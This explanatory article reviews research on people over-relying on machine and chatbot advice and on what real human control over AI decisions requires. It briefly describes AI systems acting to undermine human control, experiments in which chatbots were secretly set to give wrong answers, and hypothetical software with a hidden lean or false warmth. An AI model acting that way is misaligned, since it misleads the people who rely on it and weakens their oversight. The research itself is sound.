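# Human over-reliance on machine advice and the erosion of final human control

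## What over-reliance is and what final human control requires

Over-reliance on machine advice means following a computer's recommendation when it is wrong, or relying on it more than its quality warrants. Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from 1990s studies of aircraft cockpits and control rooms, where automatic systems had taken over much of the monitoring and calculating that crews used to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since brought the problem to hospitals, courts and offices. Over-reliance can cause errors, and it can also erode human control, because a person can keep the right to decide, and use it every day, while the machine's output determines the outcome.

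In a benefits office, for example, software reads a claim for housing support and recommends refusal on the ground that the claimant earns too much. An official opens the file, reads the recommendation, accepts it and goes on to the next claim. The office's records name the official as the person who decided, which is formally correct.

Those records don't show how the official reached the decision. One official might add up the claimant's payslips and get the same answer as the software, while another might approve the refusal only because the software recommended it. The second official is showing deference, which means adopting a machine's advice because the machine gave it, whether or not the advice is right.

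### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Deference concerns a person's reasons. Whether the official made a mistake also depends on whether the advice was good. The official may or may not defer, and the advice may be good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The official follows the advice | The official rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Good advice used | Under-reliance |
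| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Bad advice caught |

Under-reliance means rejecting machine advice that is right. If it leads to a wrong decision, it does a claimant as much harm as over-reliance. Appropriate reliance means telling good advice from bad, then following the good and rejecting the bad. A single correct decision doesn't show that an official is doing this, because an official who approves every recommendation will also be right whenever the advice is good, but will never catch bad advice.

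In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. By subtraction, they followed right advice in 54.2% of trials and wrong advice in 15.3%, or about six in ten of the times the advice was wrong. They responded correctly to the advice in roughly 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by following every recommendation.

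The same experiment compared several ways of presenting the advice. With one, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time and caught wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. People shown the second presentation followed the machine more often but were hardly better at telling when they should. They still made more correct decisions overall, because the advice was right three times in four. An office that looked only at the share of correct decisions could easily mistake this for better judgement.

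People sometimes fail to use correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time, but this rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. These rates are far lower than those in the experiment on presenting advice, but the two studies measured different things, so neither gives a general rate of over-reliance.

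Whether a decision counts as over-reliance depends partly on how a study measures it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and finds three approaches. Ten studies compare only the final decision with the advice, as the table above does. Another ten ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice, then look at the cases where person and machine disagreed. The remaining two assess whether the machine's influence helped or harmed the decision. Suppose the official would have wrongly refused the claim without any software, and the software also wrongly recommends refusal. A study that looks only at final decisions would count this as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing. A study that compares answers before and after the advice would leave the case out, because the official and the software agreed. The before-and-after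 method comes closer to measuring deference, but it also changes the situation, since few offices make officials write down their own answer before they see the machine's.

The review also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise, which limits how far the figures apply to an official with ten years in the job.

Trust differs from reliance in that it is an attitude rather than a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A survey in which officials call the software untrustworthy therefore doesn't show that they check its recommendations.

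### Automation bias, complacency and the errors they produce

Two habits explain much of why people follow a machine's wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over available contrary information. For example, an official might accept the software's finding that an income is above the limit even though the payslips in the file show it is below. Automation complacency is watching an automated system less closely because it usually works. After months of sound recommendations, the official might stop opening the payslips. The habits overlap, and in a real case it can be hard to tell which was involved.

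Early research defined automation bias slightly differently, by its results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the old dials. They used the term for errors that arise when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice instead of checking it or despite contrary signs, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

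Omission errors do not fit in the two-by-two table because there is no advice to accept or reject, but they still matter. If the benefits software marks suspicious claims and officials check only those, the software in effect recommends letting every unmarked claim through.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond; the others had only the instruments. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

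Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student obeyed none, and 23.1% obeyed all six. Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this very well, since students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

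That result fits a warning from Alberdi (2009) that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it seems to name a cause. People may miss what an alerting system misses through several mechanisms, and the usual responses, training or new procedures, do not address all of them. It is safest to use the term to describe what happened, a person following wrong advice or depending on it too much, and to leave the cause open until someone has investigated it.

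### Why deference is not in itself a mistake

The students with the faulty aid also did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They lost several correct responses on events where the aid failed but gained more on the many where it worked. If the only choice were between this aid and none, a sensible person would take the aid.

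The same reasoning applies to the official. If the software calculates income more accurately than a tired person with a stack of payslips, an official who insists on working everything out alone will wrongly refuse more claims than one who follows the software. People defer to accountants and doctors for much the same reason. Such deference is reasonable when there is evidence that the adviser is good at the kind of case at hand, and a track record on simple claims is weak evidence of how well the software will handle a claimant with three part-time jobs and a foreign pension.

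*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments, citing Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but often worse than either the person or the AI, whichever is better, would have done alone. The person often adds nothing to a good machine and sometimes makes the result worse. That is an argument for deferring more, but also a reason to doubt that a person who approves recommendations is much of a safeguard, since a safeguard has to work when the machine fails.

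### What final control requires

Organisations usually respond to concerns about machine decisions by putting a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, what an automated system proposes. Some laws now require this. The benefits office already has such an arrangement, but nothing in it prevents the official from approving two hundred refusals a day without reading them.

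Final human control is the ability of people to refuse, correct or stop a machine's decision for reasons of their own. An official who rejects every tenth recommendation to meet a quota for "human input" is not exercising this control, because the quota has nothing to do with the merits of the case.

The official needs four things to have this kind of control. The first is the right to reject the software's recommendation and have that rejection take effect. A button that sends the file back to the same software for the same answer doesn't provide this. The second is information and time, meaning the payslips, some account of why the software recommended refusal, and enough minutes to read both. The third is the skill to judge, which here means a working knowledge of the income rules, needed to interpret the payslips. The fourth is the willingness to reject the recommendation, even when that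 means extra work, a missed target, or an awkward talk with a manager if the software turns out to have been right.

The closest published account of what final human control requires is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) explains each condition. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does by intervening. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the system and the effects of intervening. Self-control is command over one's own actions, which overseers can lose if someone threatens them. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which poor working conditions can weaken.

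The two lists largely agree. Causal power combines the right to refuse with the means to make the refusal effective, and fitting intentions are close to willingness. Epistemic access covers information and, on a natural reading, the skill to use it. Information and skill should be kept separate because either can fail without the other and they need different remedies. An office can restore missing documents in an afternoon, but lost skill may take years to rebuild. Self-control is a useful addition because an official under threat may be willing to refuse and still not do it.

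All of the conditions are necessary, so oversight fails if any one is missing. How much of each a person needs depends on the setting, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also says, so a routine that is adequate for parking permits may be badly inadequate for child protection. A person who meets all the conditions may still choose to defer to the machine, and they keep control as long as they could have decided otherwise and would have noticed a reason to.

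### The present official assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the closest thing to an official summary of the evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and that its strength and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about effort suggests that staff may let more wrong recommendations stand if approving one takes a single click and refusing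 it requires a page of justification.

Bengio and colleagues are much more reserved about whether over-reliance could erode human control. They separate active loss of control, in which AI systems act to undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines it through over-reliance. Their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind. Some researchers argue that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that such effects could build up across society. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that methods to detect or measure them are lacking. That seems a fair description of the evidence, but the lack of measurements is not a good reason to assume the effects are small.

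### From advice to lost control

If over-reliance does erode human control, it probably does so through ordinary steps. People see a mind or an authority in the machine, which affects how much they trust it. They give its advice too much weight in some settings and too little in others. When a question has no single right answer, the machine's bias may decide the outcome without anyone having made an error. Checking takes effort and seldom turns up a mistake, so people check less and lose the skill through disuse. Meanwhile, regulators, courts and public agencies build the advice into their routines, lawmakers place duties on the person who signs off on the decision, and designers look for ways to make people check again.

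All of these steps could occur even if the machine wants nothing, so an argument that machines have no desire for power does not by itself rule them out. No step leads automatically to the next, since people sometimes distrust machines and sometimes correct them well. But if enough of the steps occur together, the official could keep formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision, after losing real authority over what happens to the claim.

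## Why people see intentions in machines, and what that does to trust

Attribution of intentions means explaining or predicting what a machine does by ascribing goals, beliefs or motives to it. For example, an official who says the benefits software "thinks this claimant earns too much" is explaining a program the way people usually explain each other. People do this readily, even with things much simpler than software.

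In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others saw living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fought over a girl.

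A second group of 36 was told to see the shapes as people. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of them used at least one hostile term, such as "bully", "dominating" or "power-loving". They usually called it a bully even when, in their own account, the smaller shapes had started the fight by teasing it. Heider and Simmel thought this was probably because it relentlessly hit the small triangle. When they ran the film backwards for a third group, all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more.

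### The intentional stance

Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chase" to describe their film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory on much the same practical point. He distinguished three ways of explaining a complex system. The physical stance explains behaviour by the mechanism that causes it, the design stance by its purpose, and the intentional stance by treating the system as an agent with beliefs and goals (summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

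For the benefits software, taking the physical stance would mean tracing calculations through the computer's chips, which nobody in the office can do. An official who takes the design stance knows that the software compares income with a limit, and so expects it to recommend refusal when a claimant's income is above that limit. An official who takes the intentional stance might say that the software "wants" to catch undeclared income and "suspects" this claimant of having some.

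People can see intentions in software without believing it has a mind. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can talk about a car with "its own agenda" while knowing that real mental states may need something like a brain. Treating a machine as if it had intentions is justified if doing so predicts its behavior well. A person playing a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can usefully assume that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen.

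Dennett's theory describes the stance but doesn't explain when people will take it. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed an answer in 2007, naming three influences on anthropomorphism, the ascribing of humanlike characteristics, intentions or mental states to nonhuman things. First, people know more about themselves and other people than about anything else, so they apply that knowledge to unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like humans. Second, people want company, and lonely people are more inclined to treat pets and gadgets as humanlike. Third, people want to understand and predict what is around them.

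*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the wish to understand a nonhuman thing leads people to anthropomorphise it. In five studies, people anthropomorphised a thing more when the researchers made it seem less predictable or gave them a stronger incentive to master it. A sixth study found that anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

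A chatbot meets all three conditions fairly well because it writes in ordinary language, is available at any hour and gives answers that are hard to predict. The sixth study is the worrying one for anyone who has to check a machine. An official who has decided that the software is "strict about the self-employed" may feel able to tell where it will go wrong, whether or not that description is accurate.

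### Thinking and feeling

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people perceive minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pain. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory and planning. The finding comes from 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one of 18 capacities, for instance which of the two characters was more capable of feeling pain.

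The statistical method they used, factor analysis, gives each capacity a "loading" on each dimension, and a loading close to 1 means the capacity closely tracks that dimension. Hunger loaded 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loaded 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency. Consciousness loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. A person who calls a machine conscious may therefore mean that it feels, that it thinks, or both, and the answer to a survey question about consciousness can't show which.

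According to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents saw the baby as high in experience and low in agency, and God as having agency without much experience. Kurt Gray linked perceived experience to moral rights and perceived agency to responsibility for one's actions. Agency seems more relevant to advice, since few people would choose an adviser for the ability to feel.

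### What people ascribe to language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. People tend to see them as thinkers with little or no feeling. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports a survey of 529 people in which ChatGPT scored higher on thinking than babies, animals and robots, but lower than human adults. On experience, it scored lower than everything except robots.

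An earlier survey drew more attention because it asked about consciousness. In July 2023 Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States, and two-thirds ascribed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, the University of Waterloo announced when the study came out in 2024. Heavier users ascribed more consciousness to it. But the two-thirds figure makes the belief sound firmer than it was, because it includes everyone who chose 2 or above on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. The average answer was about 26.

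Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked the same question a year later in an experiment reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Of 410 people, 57% chose something above 1, and the overall average was 21.5. That implies an average of about 37 among those who allowed for some consciousness, so even they leaned towards no. The researchers suspect that the drop from the earlier study reflects a different sample rather than a change in opinion. Belief in ChatGPT's consciousness was no longer clearly related to the use of chatbots in general, but it was associated with frequent use of companion apps such as Replika.

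These beliefs arise partly from how a chatbot writes. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and autobiographical remarks all made a system seem more conscious. It also describes the Google engineer who in 2022 declared the company's internal chatbot, LaMDA, sentient because of how it discussed emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, but the case suggests that technical expertise offers little protection against such beliefs. However, *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which the same cue made a system seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

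The way a machine is described can also affect how much of a mind people see in it. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but no different for bodily ones.

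The effect appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people. It is small, though, and may depend on the message. In a similar test, Stone varied how humanlike the wording of a news story was and found no effect.

### Does seeing a mind make people follow advice?

Much of the earlier research suggested that people trust a machine more when it seems human. Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although none of these affected how well it drove. But a name and a voice can make a machine seem cleverer, friendlier and more sensitive all at once, so it is hard to tell from such experiments which impression increased trust.

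Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied these impressions separately. They had 115 people hold 18 exchanges each with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's manner at one of three levels. The instructions varied its warmth (friendliness) and competence for 58 people, and its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling) for the other 57. People rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7 after every second exchange.

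| Trait raised from lowest to highest level | Change in rated trust | Change in rated human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No clear effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | +0.49 |

Competence increased trust the most but had no measurable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Warmth had the largest effect on how human it seemed, but comparatively little on trust. So a chatbot can become more trusted without seeming any more like a person. The participants were mostly students, with an average age under 21. They only rated their trust and did not make any decisions in which wrong advice could mislead them.

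Colombatto and colleagues did give people such decisions. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could then change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same test earlier, and it was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. Participants disagreed with the advice on 38.6% of questions and switched to it in 58.3% of those cases. Switching did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%.

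Before or after this task, each participant rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental states, ten related to intelligence and ten to experience, such as happiness or fear. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who ascribed more intelligence to ChatGPT took the advice considerably more often, while those who ascribed more experience to it took the advice slightly less often.

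Ascribed consciousness had almost no relation to taking advice, with a correlation of −0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The data did not show whether there was a slight negative link or none, but they were strong evidence against a positive link, as they were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that consciousness mixes the two other dimensions, whose effects then cancel out. That fits well with the loadings in the study by Gray and colleagues, where consciousness fell almost exactly between the two.

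Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more.

Believing that a machine is intelligent may make people defer to it, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't manipulate those beliefs. People who already liked taking ChatGPT's advice may have rated it as intelligent for that reason.

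The second experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to a causal test. Its 604 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% with no video. The companion video had again made people ascribe more mental capacities, including reasoning, to language models, but they didn't follow Theta more. This is hard to reconcile with a simple link between seeing a mind in a machine and following its advice. Perhaps the change in belief was too small to affect behaviour, or ascribing more emotional capacities made people less willing to follow Theta.

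People who watched the machine video, which explained how language models generate text, agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. They agreed with its consistent answers about as often as anyone else. Knowing something about how the models work seems to have helped them notice when an answer contradicted itself, which is closer to appropriate reliance than general suspicion would be.

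On factual questions, then, how much people follow a machine's advice seems to depend on how capable they think it is, and hardly at all on whether they think it can feel. Colombatto and colleagues raise the possibility that advice about a marriage or a bereavement might work differently, and none of these experiments rules that out.

### Trust in a machine without motives

People may also trust a machine for the opposite reason, because they think it has no mind. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that a machine is objective, precise and free of personal bias because it is a machine. An official might prefer the software's assessment of a claim to a colleague's, believing that software isn't swayed by prejudice, favouritism or mood.

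Some of the results above fit this idea, though none tests it directly. People who saw Chen and colleagues' tool video rated their trust in language models at 4.77 out of 7, against 4.31 for those who saw the companion video. But the tool video covered tasks that language models are good for, so its viewers may have been impressed by the models' usefulness rather than their neutrality. People's slight reluctance to take advice from a ChatGPT they see as having feelings also fits the idea. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and if so, a machine without emotions would seem steadier.

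A machine can easily seem both clever and without a stake in the matter, which gives people two reasons to defer to it. In Stone's survey, people rated ChatGPT high on thinking and low on experience, which roughly fits that description. Both reasons come from an impression of what kind of thing the machine is, formed before checking how often it has been right.

### Is it a mistake to ascribe intentions?

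One view is that ascribing intentions is a good way to predict complicated systems and needs no other justification. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. In the study, 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people played simple strategic games against a computer. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers compared mathematical models of the players' choices. In some models, the player only repeats choices that have been rewarded. In others, the player has beliefs about what the opponent will do and how the opponent will react.

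They found clear signs of the second kind of reasoning in language models, though the degree varied widely between models. Describing such a system as if it had beliefs is therefore sometimes a better way to predict what it will do in a game. Sohail and colleagues caution that identical choices need not come from the same process.

The opposing view starts from that caution. When people ascribe an intention to another person, they can usually infer a good deal more about that person. Someone who can explain the rules on housing support clearly can usually apply them too, and someone who sounds worried about a family usually is. These connections may not hold for a machine. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people took fluent output as evidence of understanding even when the system's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. It also cites a review which found that people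 ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they themselves agreed had none, so correcting the underlying belief may not help much. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that users misled in this way may wrongly trust a chatbot, or neglect other people for it.

It is harder to say whether ascribing experience to software is an error, because nobody can check. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that neither experts nor anyone else knows whether AI systems will be conscious, and that the question will remain unclear. An official deciding on a claim can leave that question open, but does need to know whether the software's recommendations are sound. Ascribing a goal to the software helps with this as long as the official treats the goal as a guess and tests it before relying on it. For example, "It is trying to catch undeclared income" is a decent guess if it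 leads the official to look at how the software handles one-off payments.

### False goodwill and false neutrality

Two such mistakes matter most for human control, and the first is seeing goodwill where there is none. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, the chatbot's warmth came from a few lines of instructions that could as easily have made it cold. People still trusted the warmer versions more and rated them slightly more competent. Suppose the benefits software introduced its recommendations with "I've looked carefully at this family's situation, and I'm sorry to say". Some officials would then check the payslips less closely, although the sentence is no evidence that the software cares or even that it calculated carefully. A human colleague's concern for the claimant is a reason to expect that the colleague took trouble over the file, but a developer can make software sound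 concerned without making its calculations any more careful.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a machine without motives must be neutral. The data a system learned from, or the people who set it up, can make it consistently favour one outcome. If the agency's managers asked the developer above all to prevent overpayments, the software may recommend refusal whenever the evidence is unclear. Each recommendation would look reasonable on its own, and an official who believes that software is neutral would have no reason to compare them. Finding out how much such a bias can influence people requires experiments with advisers that have a hidden aim.

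The two errors need different checks. An official who suspects false goodwill can ignore the machine's tone and read the payslips, but a lean in the machine's advice may not show up in any single file. Finding one requires counting how many of a few hundred borderline claims went against the claimant.

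## How much weight people give to machine advice

People's statements about a machine do not reliably predict how much they follow its advice, so researchers often measure that directly. In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, because the person, the "judge", makes the decision and the adviser can only influence it.

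### Measuring the pull of advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose an official guesses that a claimant worked 40 hours last month, sees the software's estimate of 60, and settles on 55. The official has moved 15 hours out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers can't use those cases.

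People usually give too little weight to advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite earlier research in which people moved only 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate. If the adviser is picked at random, people would generally do better to move halfway, because the two people's errors often partly cancel out.

A high weight of advice doesn't by itself show over-reliance. With the same weight of 0.75, the software's advice cut the official's error from 18 hours to 3 if the claimant really worked 58 hours, but raised it from 2 hours to 13 if the true figure was 42. An average weight also doesn't show how individuals behaved, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people copied it and the other half ignored it.

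To detect over-reliance, researchers have to know which advice was wrong. They can then work out the share of wrong advice that people accept and the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. An official who accepts eight of the wrong ones and rejects nine of the 90 right ones has accepted 80% of the wrong advice and rejected 10% of the right advice. Researchers need both figures because an official could reduce the first to zero by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything.

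Many experiments don't report these shares. When Raees and Papangelis searched for studies of appropriate reliance, they excluded several that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answers. Calculating the two shares also requires a known right answer, which many decisions don't have.

### Do people distrust algorithms or prefer them?

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use the title phrase for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm, which can lead to less accurate forecasts. They cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

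In the first experiment, 361 people played university admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice stage, some people watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for the next ten students.

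The model would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. But those who had watched it were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had skipped the practice stage and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Seeing their own predictions, which had larger errors than the model's, did not clearly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

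Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, and in a task about air passengers where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the kind of evidence that should have led people to choose the model led them to under-rely on it.

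Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound too low) and let them guess again. Some people read that the advice came from other participants, while others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. The researchers repeated the comparison with predictions about the pop charts and whether one person would find another attractive.

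| Task | Weight of advice, "other people" | Weight of advice, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting song rankings | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In a further experiment, 39 of 52 people chose to hear from an algorithm rather than from another participant. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. It seems to have surprised researchers in their field. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the result on romantic attraction, the researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

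Algorithm appreciation differs from over-reliance. The advice in the table averaged the guesses of dozens or hundreds of people, so it deserved more than half the weight. People gave it less than half under either label, though they under-relied on it less when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

### What reconciles the two findings

The most important difference is that the people in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than the human. So people may well start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it once they see it fail. But in an older study that Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make errors.

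How strongly people prefer an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the air-passenger task without showing anyone's past record, and found that people's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore probably just people's confidence in their own judgment.

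Expertise strengthens people's confidence in their own judgment, sometimes without good reason. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied less on an algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Experienced benefits officials may be more like these professionals than like the novices in most experiments.

The subject of the advice explains less than one might expect. In some earlier studies people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, which suggests that they resist algorithms in matters of taste. But people gave the algorithm more weight when judging romantic attraction, which is also a matter of taste. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposal, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves.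 That might fit the matchmaking task, but it doesn't fit the task of guessing a stranger's weight, which involves no decision for oneself or others.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on how the choice is set up. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose either the model's forecasts or their own for all ten predictions, with no chance to correct a forecast that looked wrong. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A literature review by Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) similarly concluded that people resist algorithms that act on their own more than those that only advise. People also resist algorithms more when the human alternative is an expert, themselves or someone close to them.

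Organisations give a person the final say partly so that someone can reject a machine's advice, but having the final say may make people more willing to accept it.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In most of this research, the advice came from simple models and was just a number, without an explanation. Chatbots answer in fluent prose and give reasons, and recent experiments suggest that people accept such answers very readily.

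In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

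The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o while they answered seven questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on roughly half of the questions, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

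The later experiments added either a time limit or both immediate feedback and a payment for each right answer. The table covers only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
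| Third, payment and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |

With payment and feedback, people accepted less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, which is closer to appropriate reliance. Algorithm aversion would have led them to accept less of both. The figures leave out anyone who stopped consulting the chatbot, so they don't rule out aversion. But people could accept or reject each answer separately here, which probably made it easier to keep using the chatbot after seeing it fail.

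Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. By their count, people surrendered 73.2% of the time when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The count is based on people's answers, not on how much they scrutinised the advice. Someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still answered 10 cents would count as having surrendered.

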